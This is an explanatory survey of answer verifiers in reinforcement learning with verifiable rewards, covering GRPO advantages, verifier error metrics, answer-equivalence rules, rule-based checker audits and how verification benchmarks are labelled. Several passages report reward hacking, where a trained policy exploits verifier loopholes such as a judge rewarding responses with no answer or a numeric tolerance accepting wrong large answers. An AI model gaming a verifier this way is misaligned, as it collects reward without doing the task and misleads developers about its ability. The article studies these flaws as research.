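# Benchmarks for language models that check answers in reinforcement learning

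## What an answer verifier does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions with known answers. The model attempts each question several times, an automatic checker compares each attempt with the known answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for the later stages of training a language model, in which a verification function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the approach with its R1 model in January 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, now rely on RLVR.

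The model being trained is called the policy, the stored answer is the reference answer, and the verifier decides whether the policy's answer matches the reference. Early verifiers were mostly short programs. Many are now language models, which make mistakes of their own, so several research groups have built benchmarks to measure how often a verifier is right. Each benchmark is a fixed set of responses with labels that humans have checked.

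### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step. Each step therefore required 512 verdicts before the model's parameters could be updated. The full run of 10,400 steps required about 5.3 million, far more than people could supply.

The verifier's part in this is a function of three inputs. Write q for the question, a for the reference answer and y for the policy's response. Then

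V(q, a, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches a, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier's output is used as the reward. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into two steps. The verifier must first find the final answer in the response, which is hard when a model writes pages of working and replaces an earlier answer after finding a mistake. It must then decide whether the final answer is equivalent to the reference, even if the two are written differently, such as "100" and "one hundred".

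This function does not check the reasoning. A response that reaches the right number by a bad argument gets a reward of 1, and if the reference answer is wrong, a verifier that compares answers perfectly will reward the wrong answer.

### Three kinds of verifier

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer using string, numeric or symbolic rules. The usual example is math-verify, an open-source library that finds the answer with text patterns and then tests whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference. It takes very little compute to run, but it can reject a correct answer written in a notation its rules don't cover.

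A general-purpose judge is an ordinary language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the response in a prompt and replies YES or NO. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, as such a judge. These judges can handle varied phrasing, but *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they need frequent prompt changes for different subjects and answer types, and that they sometimes give wrong verdicts because they hallucinate.

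A trained verifier is a language model, usually a small one, that its developers have fine-tuned for this one decision. To build xVerify, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 language models, labelled them with GPT-4o and human annotators, and trained 14 verifiers with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 43,204 examples. They say they built the verifiers for evaluation, where the same comparison produces a test score instead of a reward. A verifier's size matters a good deal in reinforcement learning because a verifier that generates text can use about as much computation as the policy uses to write the responses, as Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *VerifyBench*.

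### From verdicts to an update

A reward of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the training algorithm how far to move. Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same question. If the group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

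where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. GRPO assigns this number to every token (word or piece of a word) in the response. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely next time and a negative one makes them less likely. Two further terms in the algorithm keep any single update from going too far.

The table shows what happens in a group of four responses, of which only the first is correct, under accurate verdicts and under three patterns of error. σ is calculated by dividing by G, as in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

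| What the verifier does | Rewards | μ | σ | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges all four correctly | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Also accepts one wrong response | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Rejects the correct response | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Rejects the correct one and accepts a wrong one | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |

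In the second row a single false acceptance changes every advantage in the group. The wrong response now gets exactly the same push as the right one, whose own advantage falls from +1.73 to +1, while the two remaining wrong responses get a harder push away. In the third row the group teaches nothing, since there is no contrast between accepted and rejected responses. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes σ would give +1.5 and −0.5 in the first row, with the same pattern.)

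The size of the update does not reveal the error either. Bay and Yearick prove that with rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update for a question equals σ times the difference between the average direction that favours the accepted responses and the average direction that favours the rejected ones. When the verifier accepts k of the G responses, σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest when it accepts half of them. Accepting a wrong response in the example raises σ from 0.43 to 0.50, so GRPO gives the question more weight because of the verifier's mistake.

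Groups are often unanimous, meaning that their responses are all correct or all wrong. If the policy solves a question with probability p, and its attempts are independent, a group of G responses is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous, using solve rates for 215,608 problems from a mathematics dataset called Big-Math. Under an accurate verifier these groups produce no update. But when every response to a hard question is wrong, one false acceptance gives a wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 (in a group of four), and the group has no correct response to offset it.

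### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms this way. Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 responses, of which 300 are correct and 700 wrong. These counts are invented, but the mix is close to that of VerifyBench-Hard, the harder of two benchmarks by Yan and colleagues, which has 291 correct responses and 709 wrong ones.

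| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Response is wrong | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

All the usual metrics come from these four inner cells.

| Metric | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 870 / 1,000 = 0.87 |
| Precision | share of accepted responses that are correct | 240 / 310 = 0.77 |
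| Recall | share of correct responses that the verifier accepts | 240 / 300 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts | 70 / 700 = 0.10 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of correct responses that the verifier rejects | 60 / 300 = 0.20 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.79 |
| Macro F1 | mean of the F1 for correct responses and the F1 for wrong ones | (0.79 + 0.91) / 2 = 0.85 |
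| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.87 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.69 |

Recall is 1 minus the FNR. For the second F1 in the macro average, "wrong" is the class to detect, so precision is 630 / 690 and recall is 630 / 700. Calculating kappa requires an estimate of how often verdicts and labels would agree by chance. The verifier accepts 31% of responses, and 30% of all responses are correct, so chance agreement is 0.31 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.70 = 0.576. A verifier that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 0.70 on this set but a kappa of 0.

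Precision is the share of rewards that went to correct responses. Here 70 of the 310 rewards, or 23%, went to wrong responses, even though the verifier accepts only a tenth of wrong responses. Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives J, which measures how much signal the reward retains when the errors are random. Here J is 0.70.

### How the task differs from ranking and from judging unaided

Reward models, which developers use to score responses when training on human preferences, take only the question and the response as input. Their scores have no common scale, so the usual benchmarks give a reward model two responses and count how often the better one gets the higher score. A reward model can pass this test even when both responses are wrong, as long as it scores the less bad one higher. A verifier has to accept or reject each response separately, and must be able to reject all of them.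 A judge without a reference answer can also give a yes or no, but it first has to work out the right answer or find the flaw in the response. With a reference answer, most of that work is already done, and the judge only has to compare the response with the reference.

Yan and colleagues measured how much a reference answer improves a judge's accuracy. Their main benchmark, VerifyBench, pairs each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one wrong response, so guessing would score 50%. They ran twelve general-purpose judges on it with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Without it, eleven of the judges were 5.6 to 19.0 percentage points less accurate.

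| Judge | Change without the reference (points) | Accuracy with it (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −16.90 | 95.80 | 78.90 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −13.65 | 93.80 | 80.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | −8.25 | 83.25 | 75.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −19.00 | 81.10 | 62.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −5.60 | 60.95 | 55.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | +0.35 | 44.15 | 44.50 |

Removing the reference answer raised Qwen3-32B's error rate about fivefold, from 4.2% of verdicts to 21.1%. The judges that lost the least accuracy were already weak with the reference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was not far above guessing even then, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the only judge that did not get worse, scored below 50% both times. The competent judges lost a lot of accuracy whatever their size, and the best of them scored 80.15% without a reference, lower than Qwen3-1.7B with one. Yan and colleagues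 also turned the same questions into pairs of responses and gave them to existing reward models, again without the reference. Every reward model ranked the correct response higher in fewer than 80% of pairs.

### Why training moved from rules to models

When a reference is available, a program can be enough to check answers, as it was for DeepSeek. R1-Zero had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it, and its code had to pass a set of test cases. DeepSeek-AI says it did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen that they were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to collect reward without doing the task better. Retraining the reward models to keep up with the policy would also have required more computation and made training more complex. DeepSeek-AI did use them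 for general conversation, which has no reference answers to check against.

Three months later, in April, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) described the opposite choice for the same kind of problem. Its Seed-Verifier is a language model that follows human-written principles. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns YES if the two answers are essentially equivalent, so 524288 should count as a match for 2¹⁹. The team wanted a method that would extend to more kinds of question than rules could handle. To stop the policy from guessing, the team had turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones, and a free-form answer is harder for a rule to match than a letter. As well as using the verifier, the team rewrote some mathematics problems to have integer answers, which are about the easiest to compare.

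In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended RLVR to medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education, where a reference answer may be a sentence that a correct response will seldom repeat word for word. They found that different language models mostly gave the same verdicts on such responses as long as an expert had written the reference answer, and that a 7-billion-parameter model could learn to judge them.

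A policy can still exploit a verifier that sees the reference answer, so DeepSeek's concern remains. Seed's team reported that a verifier that answers without reasoning leaves loopholes for the policy to exploit, and trained a second version that writes out its analysis first. Zhao and colleagues saw a training run collapse when their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewarded responses that contained no answer, even though it had the reference answer for every question.

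## When two answers count as the same, and where rule-based checkers go wrong

A verifier can make a mistake in finding the final answer or in matching it with the reference. Chen and colleagues defined the task for xVerify with a function for each step.

### Finding the final answer

Let A(r) be the set of candidate answers in a response r to a question q. Each candidate a gets a score S(a, q) for how well it suits the question, and the final answer is the candidate with the highest score:

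ε(q, r) = the a in A(r) that maximises S(a, q).

The score depends on the candidate and the question, but not on where the candidate appears in the response. Suppose a model gives 12, finds a mistake and ends its response with 15. Both numbers may fit the question equally well, and only their order shows that the model replaced 12 with 15. Chen and colleagues told their human annotators to judge the later answer when a response states one answer and then derives a different one, but the formula has no such rule.

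The formula is also undefined when A(r) is empty, for example when a response reaches its length limit before giving an answer. The annotators marked such responses incorrect, but if a response had already given a clear answer and was cut off while checking it, they judged that answer. In training, a developer can either give a truncated response a reward of zero or leave it out of the update. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalizing truncated responses adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. They also report that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

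### Deciding whether two answers are equivalent

For the second step Chen and colleagues define three comparisons. The mathematical comparison ψ_math repairs small syntax errors, makes the notation uniform, simplifies the algebra and makes the physical units consistent, and it passes if the two results are identical. The natural-language comparison ψ_nl measures how similar two texts are in meaning and passes if the similarity reaches a threshold τ. The symbolic comparison ψ_sym unifies character codes, fonts and the notation of particular fields, then compares character by character. The full rule requires all three to pass:

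ψ = 1 if ψ_math = 1 and ψ_nl = 1 and ψ_sym = 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the reference answer is 0.5 and a response ends in 1/2, the mathematical comparison passes. If the symbolic comparison also received the whole answer, it would fail, because no change of font or character code turns 1/2 into 0.5, and the rule would reject a correct response. Chen and colleagues describe the inputs as the mathematical, natural-language and symbolic parts of each answer, which suggests that the other two comparisons have no input here. If so, the rule works only if comparing two empty inputs counts as a pass, which the definition does not specify.

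Requiring every part to match makes sense for a mixed answer. If the reference is "x = 3, and the series converges", a response with the right number but "diverges" should fail, and a rule that needed only one part to match would accept it. But dividing answers into parts causes trouble when the two answers are of different kinds. A reference of 100 has only a mathematical part and a response of "one hundred" has only a linguistic one, so there are no corresponding parts to compare, although Chen and colleagues use this pair as an example of equivalent answers.

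None of this directly affects xVerify's verdicts, because the trained model never computes the three functions. It learned its standard of equivalence from its training labels.

### Hard cases

**Decimals and rounding.** A checker can confirm that 1/2 equals 0.5 by evaluating both, but 1/3 and 0.33 are different numbers, so it also needs a policy on rounding. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, which wraps the Math-Verify library, rounds decimals to six places by default, so it would accept 0.333333 for 1/3 and reject 0.33. Yan and colleagues instructed the judges on VerifyBench to ignore whether an answer is approximate, so a judge that followed the prompt would accept both. If the question asked for two decimal places, 0.33 is right, but a checker given only the two answers can't take that into account.

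**Units.** The same prompt lists units among the details to ignore. This is harmless when the question specifies the unit and the response omits it, but a judge that took the instruction literally would accept 5 m when the correct answer is 5 km. Chen and colleagues instead ask for consistent units, which requires converting 5,000 m to 5 km. Deleting the unit takes less work. The mathematics parser for the reinforcement learning framework AReaL (inclusionAI, 2025) has a hand-made list of unit words, including "degree", "mph", "kmph" and "monkey". A checker that deletes such words can match "12 monkey" with 12, but it will also match 60 mph with 60 kmph.

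**Unsimplified formulas.** Two expressions can be equal without looking alike. One VerifyBench question asks for the range of a hyperbola's eccentricity e. The reference answer, as quoted by the judge, is e ≥ (√5 + 1)/2, and the response ends with e ≥ √((3 + √5)/2). Squaring the first bound gives (3 + √5)/2, so the two are equal, and deriving the range from the question gives the same bound. The judge, one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, showed that the bounds were equal and accepted the response. The human label is "false", which looks like an annotation error.

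**Rearranged equations.** The equations x + 2y = 3 and 2x + 4y = 6 describe the same line, but simplifying each side separately never makes them identical. The checker has to test whether they have the same solutions. If the question asked for a particular form, such as y on its own, an equivalent equation in another form does not answer it.

**Several values in another order.** Order doesn't matter for the roots 1 and −2, but it does for the coordinates of a point. Notation doesn't always show whether order matters. The taxonomy of answers by Yan and colleagues gives (1,2,3) as an example of a set, where order is irrelevant, and (1,2) as an example of a vector, where it matters.

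Whether "NaCl" matches "sodium chloride" depends on which of Chen and colleagues' rules applies. Their symbolic comparison includes field-specific notation, so it could treat the two as equivalent. Their instructions to annotators require strict string matching for short answers such as names, places and dates, and under that rule the two don't match. Yan and colleagues separate questions that need a particular word from questions where the meaning is enough, but someone still has to decide which kind a chemistry question is.

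A response to a multiple-choice question may name option B but write out the text of option C. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to go by the text, so a response with the right letter and the wrong text is incorrect. A program that extracts only the letter would mark it correct.

**A right answer from wrong steps.** The VerifyBench prompt instructs the judge to ignore errors in the working. One item in VerifyBench-Hard asks whether an investigation team had sufficient resources, and the reference answer is "no". The annotators marked the response "No, the context does not provide enough information" as correct, although it makes a different claim. Chen and colleagues were stricter in one respect, since their annotators rejected a response that contained the right answer but was irrelevant to the question. Gupta and Joshi point out that the classification depends on what the designer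 wants to reward. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer from flawed steps is a false positive.

### How a rule-based checker works

Hugging Face's Math-Verify works in four stages. It first searches the text for something that looks like an answer, which can be LaTeX (the markup language for mathematics), a plain expression such as 1/2, or a literal string such as an option letter. A parser then turns that answer into a mathematical object. According to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify by huggingface*, a third-party summary, the parser handles Unicode symbols, units, sets and matrices, among other things. Next, normalisation removes differences in notation. Finally, the library compares the two answers numerically, symbolically or, for equations and inequalities, as relations.

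Math-Verify's documentation, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, gives an example with {1,3} ∪ {2,4} as the reference and {1,2,3,4} as the response. A string comparison would treat them as different, but Math-Verify parses both as sets, evaluates the union and returns True. The documentation warns that the reference must be passed first and the response second. It also recommends fixing the version of ANTLR4, the software that runs the parser, because the library supports three versions.

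According to its release notes, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* has, since version 0.8.0, passed internal errors on to the caller only if the developer turns on an option. Otherwise it writes them to a low-priority log, so a training run with the default setting could record a parsing failure as a wrong answer without anyone noticing. The same version improved the handling of boxed answers that contain units, percentages or several values, so updating the library can change a checker's verdicts.

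Developers also copy rules from each other. A grader for AReaL by inclusionAI takes most of its logic from the code released with MATH and borrows from four other projects, including DeepSeek-Math. Despite this shared ancestry, checkers perform very differently on the same responses. On the 2,331 mathematics responses in the test set of VAR, the dataset built for xVerify, Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of six rule-based tools:

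| Tool | Accuracy on mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 86.70 |
| OpenCompass | 84.73 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 84.30 |
| OpenAI Simple Evals | 76.88 |
| UltraEval | 56.89 |
| LM Eval Harness | 28.27 |

Math-Verify's advantage disappears outside mathematics. On VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues measured its accuracy at 85.6% for numbers and 75.6% for expressions, but 55.0% for multiple-choice answers and 51.6% for text, little better than guessing. The errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers on mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 but an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93.

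### Xin's audit of four checkers

Hugging Face had reported that an evaluation tool accepted only about 94% of its reference answers when it compared each one with itself, and had attributed the failures to LaTeX parsing. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) investigated which answers cause such failures. The method needs no human labels. It rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop, and has the checker compare the two versions. Any rejection is a false negative. Rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, test for false positives.

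Xin applied 43 rewrites, in 14 groups, to 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the existing datasets. The audit covered four checkers: Math-Verify in its default setting, which extracts LaTeX; Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions; the string normaliser from DeepSeek-Math; and a reference program that tries an exact string match, then a numeric comparison, then a symbolic one. Together they produced 307,420 verdicts. Xin listed the kinds of answer each checker is meant to handle and counted errors only on those, so that a checker not meant for sets was not penalised for rejecting them.

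| Checker | Equivalent pairs | Accepted (%) | Verdict returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Three-stage program | 31,266 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 31,266 | 79.9 | 100.0 |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8 | 100.0 |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the counts in the table differ because the audit leaves out the groups that a checker is not meant to handle. For instance, the string normaliser is not scored on sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every one of those pairs. Xin publishes the rejection rates for the omitted groups separately. Adding these groups back puts all four checkers on the same 31,266 pairs. The normaliser's acceptance rate then falls to about 87%, level with the three-stage program, and the rate for Math-Verify with plain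 expressions falls to about 42%. The checkers do differ, but the ranking at the top depends on which answers count. It also changes when Xin excludes the synthetic answers, with the three-stage program accepting 88.3% and the normaliser 87.8%.

The three-stage program never rejected a correct answer that it managed to judge. All of its failures were crashes or parsing errors, and it returned no verdict on any of the 634 set pairs or the 2,062 unreduced fractions. Xin reports missing verdicts separately from rejections, since a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have a false positive rate of zero. The distinction is also useful in training, because a developer can detect a missing verdict and send the response to another verifier, whereas a wrongful rejection gets the same zero reward as a correct one.

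#### Full stops and line breaks

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. The checker accepts `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX code for one half, but rejects it when a full stop or a line break follows. Xin concludes that the problem is mostly simple text cleaning, and that the earlier explanation, difficult LaTeX grammar, was wrong.

The 93.0% depends on the mix of tests. About half the pairs (15,704 of 31,266) test whitespace and punctuation, and the default setting rejected 37.2% of those. It rejected a similar share of the set pairs, 37.5%, but there are too few of them to add much to the total. Real responses will contain these variations in other proportions, as Xin acknowledges. The audit shows that a harmless full stop can turn a reward of 1 into 0, but not how often this happens in training.

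The same caution applies to Xin's claim that the audit's figures are a lower bound on the false negative rates near 38% that others have reported for real responses. Math-Verify's error rate would have risen or fallen with the number of full stops in the rewrites. Gupta and Joshi also cite a figure of 38.5%, from an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, but this is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which can be very different from the false negative rate.

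Extraction also had a large effect. Xin tested answers inside a LaTeX box, the format that many training prompts require. Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of these in its default setting and 8.0% when restricted to plain expressions, and the string normaliser accepted none. When the answer followed the words "The answer is", the acceptance rates were 39.6%, 28.2% and 48.9%, respectively. Xin doesn't count these failures as defects, because a normaliser may expect another program to have extracted the answer already. But a developer who combines the wrong programs would get the same failures. Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so readers can't tell much about how a model was scored from the library's name alone.

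#### Wrong answers from 10,000 upwards

The three-stage program also accepts some wrong answers, through its numeric comparison. It treats a response a as equal to the reference g when

|a − g| / |g| ≤ 0.0001.

The program accepts a response if its relative difference from the reference is at most 0.0001, so it rejects 10,000 when the reference is 9,999 but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The program rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. Its false positive rate was therefore 0% in the first group, 100% in the second and 16.0% overall. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287 answers.

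The tolerance grows with the reference answer. For a reference of one million, the program would accept any answer within 100. That is reasonable for a physical measurement but not for a counting problem, where an answer that is off by one is wrong. The program makes this error consistently, rewarding the same wrong answer to the same question every time. Xin did no training runs, so the audit does not show whether a policy would learn to exploit this error.

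### Which answers language models misjudge

A full stop in an answer doesn't confuse a language model, but the hard cases above are still hard for it. Yan and colleagues divided the four answer types in VerifyBench into 18 subtypes and reported the accuracy of four general-purpose judges on each. The table shows the subtypes they call error-prone, except complex numbers, and some easier ones for comparison. The number of responses in each subtype can be worked out from the percentages.

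| Subtype | Responses | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 64 | 96.88 | 96.88 | 93.75 | 65.62 |
| Several values | 62 | 96.77 | 87.10 | 79.03 | 62.90 |
| Formula | 130 | 91.54 | 84.62 | 67.69 | 56.92 |
| Equation | 64 | 87.50 | 78.12 | 70.31 | 60.94 |
| Interval | 128 | 96.09 | 94.53 | 82.81 | 60.94 |
| One option correct | 164 | 99.39 | 98.17 | 92.07 | 59.15 |
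| Several options correct | 168 | 98.21 | 94.05 | 77.98 | 49.40 |
| Text, specific wording | 344 | 93.60 | 93.31 | 81.69 | 59.01 |
| Text, same meaning | 156 | 90.38 | 85.26 | 69.87 | 54.49 |

Equations are the hardest subtype for Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, and formulas are the hardest for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o make many more mistakes than Qwen3-32B on answers with several values or several correct options, which Qwen3-32B nearly always judges correctly. The samples are small, so a handful of different questions could change the order of the subtypes. Qwen3-32B's 87.50% accuracy on equations means eight mistakes in 64 responses, compared with two in 64 for integers.

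Yan and colleagues attribute the errors to judges that do not fully understand the question or what it asks for. Judges often reject a response that lists the right values in a different order from the reference. They also tend to reject an unsimplified formula because it looks different, without working out whether the two are equal. Both explanations concern false negatives, but the subtype results give only accuracy, so they do not show how many mistakes on equations or formulas were wrongful acceptances.

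The four misjudgements that Yan and colleagues print do not fit the explanation well. In the hyperbola question, the judge did work out that the two expressions were equal. Another question is about the difference between five apples and six. The reference is 1 and the response is −1, which the judge rejected and the annotators accepted. In the third, the response was that Lily is possibly yellow but that the text does not state it. The annotators counted this as a match for "yellow", and the judge did not. In the last, the judge found that the response had picked the same three true statements as the reference, but the annotators had marked the response wrong. In each case the judge gave a coherent reason for its verdict, and the disagreement was over how strictly to compare the answers or over the label itself.

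## How the verification benchmarks are built and labelled

A verifier's score depends on labels produced by people and other models, and the labelling methods differ considerably across the main benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks, from unrelated teams, are both named VerifyBench.

### VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard

Yan and colleagues started from 41 existing datasets, 16 in mathematics, 21 in logic and 4 in general reasoning, with about 123,000 questions in total. Every question came with a reference answer, often a whole worked solution, so the verifier has to find the final answer in both the reference and the response. One question is how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The reference lists them all and ends with a total of 12. The response gives six positive and six negative integers but has 6 in its final box, and the annotators marked it wrong.

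Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, sorted the questions by answer type into numbers, expressions, multiple choice and text. Yan and colleagues excluded proofs and open-ended questions and drew 2,000 questions of each type. Twenty-two models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model, to DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each answered all 8,000 questions once.

This produced 176,000 responses, too many for a small team to read, so Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged them first. For each question, Yan and colleagues then drew two responses that Llama had accepted and two that it had rejected, which left 32,000 for people to check. A question could supply all four only if Llama had accepted at least two of its responses and rejected at least two.

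The four primary annotators were one undergraduate and three people at master's level, all with some months of research experience on reasoning in language models. At least two of them labelled each question, and one of two doctoral students settled any disagreement. The annotators saw the question, the reference answer and four responses, along with Llama's verdicts, and had to correct any wrong verdict. They could skip items they weren't confident about, and an item left the pool as soon as any annotator marked it invalid.

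The human labels showed that Llama's verdicts were biased, which left the data unbalanced. To balance it, Yan and colleagues kept 250 questions for each of the four answer types, with one correct and one wrong response per question, so VerifyBench has 2,000 items.

For VerifyBench-Hard, 18 open models wrote about 1.45 million responses to questions from the same datasets. Closed models would have cost too much at that scale. Five models then judged each response: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B. Yan and colleagues kept only the responses on which the judges split three to two. They sampled 2,000 of these across subjects and sources and gave them to the annotators, this time without showing them any model's verdict.

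Half of the 2,000 responses were unsuitable, leaving 1,000 responses to 945 questions. Of these, 430 are multiple-choice answers and 88 are expressions. Yan and colleagues did not balance the labels, and 709 of the responses are wrong. They explain this by saying that larger models tend to accept wrong answers. One wrong response, to a request to sort 19 words alphabetically, gives 17 words in the right order but leaves out "cortex" and "foot". A judge that only checks the order would accept it.

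### The science benchmark with the same name

The benchmark by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) is also called *VerifyBench*. It has 3,989 questions, about 1,000 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Subject specialists picked the questions by hand, looking for problems at the level of university courses or national and international competitions. Reviewers with master's degrees or doctorates then removed questions with ambiguous wording or irrelevant content, in two rounds according to the preprint. The team set no fixed list of answer types because they wanted answers in many forms.

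All the responses come from one model, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. It wrote one response to each question, averaging 4,553 tokens, and put its final answer in a box. The responses often contain intermediate results that the model later revises, which makes them harder to judge. They probably resemble what a verifier receives when the policy is a reasoning model, but they reflect only one such model.

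Two annotators labelled each response and an independent reviewer checked their work. Two annotators then cross-checked 200 questions from each subject, 800 in all. The annotators took disputed cases to the team responsible for the standards, which added the difficult examples to the guidelines as the work went on.

Li and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.88 to 0.92 between annotators but don't say which statistic they used. If the score is the share of items on which two annotators agreed, they disagreed on 8% to 12%. If it is a statistic that corrects for chance, the disagreement is smaller. With Cohen's kappa, for example, it would be 4% to 6%, because about 45% of the responses are correct and two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. Either way, the disagreement is high enough to matter when comparing two good verifiers whose scores differ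 by one or two points.

Under the annotation rules, annotators accepted "sodium chloride" for "NaCl" in chemistry, and both common names and the standard names of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. In biology, they accepted accurate everyday and Latin terms, and in physics they checked units and allowed valid conversions. They marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but then gave a different final answer.

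The rules also required annotators to use the context and the intermediate steps when they compared the answers. But in two of the four settings in which Li and colleagues tested verifiers, the verifier received only the content of the box. If the box contained "5" and the working made clear that this meant 5 km, only the annotator could use that information.

### VAR

Chen and colleagues built VAR to train verifiers as well as to test them. They took questions from 24 datasets, mostly in English or Chinese, and divided them into multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification. Nineteen models answered them under eight kinds of prompt, with or without worked examples, a request to reason step by step, and a required format for the final answer. This gave 191,600 responses, from which Chen and colleagues sampled three sets:

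- a training set of 36,941 responses, from 15 models and 17 datasets
- a test set of 5,194 responses, from the same models and datasets
- a generalization set of 5,366 responses, from all 19 models and the other 7 datasets

GPT-4o labelled every response in the three sets twice, with a different prompt each time. Eight annotators checked every response in the test and generalization sets. In the training set, they checked only the harder mathematics problems and the responses on which GPT-4o's two labels differed. The work took 15 working days. The test and generalization sets contain 10,560 responses before augmentation, so the annotators averaged about 88 each per day, in addition to their work on the training set.

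Chen and colleagues then added altered copies of some items. For multiple-choice questions, they replaced the option letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, or added and removed wrong options. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of a reference answer and also rewrote the final answers in responses. Other copies changed the sentence that gives the answer, for instance from "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B". The test set grew to 6,122 items, about 15% of them additions, and the generalization set grew to 6,468. An added mathematics item is labelled correctly only if GPT-4o's new expression has the same value as the old one.

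Test items also overlap because many responses answer the same problem. VAR's test set contains 186 responses to the 10 problems in the test split of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. That is an average of about 19 per problem, so a verifier that misunderstands one problem can lose many points.

The class balance follows from the scores that Chen and colleagues published. If e is the share of wrong verdicts and TP is the share of all items that the verifier correctly accepts, then

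F1 = 2TP / (2TP + e), so TP = F1 × e / (2(1 − F1)).

One of their verifiers, xVerify-7B-I, has an accuracy of 97.50% and an F1 of 97.41% on the test set. It therefore misjudges 2.5% of the responses, and the F1 implies that it correctly accepts 47.0%. Correct responses that it rejects add at most 2.5 points, so between 47% and 50% of the test responses are correct. About 70% of the classification responses are correct, but the same calculation gives only 20% to 24% for the mathematics part of the generalization set.

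### VerifierBench

Liu and colleagues collected 1,325,293 responses from more than 50 models on 15 datasets, which cover knowledge, mathematics, science and general reasoning. They filtered these in three rounds to find the ones that are hard to judge.

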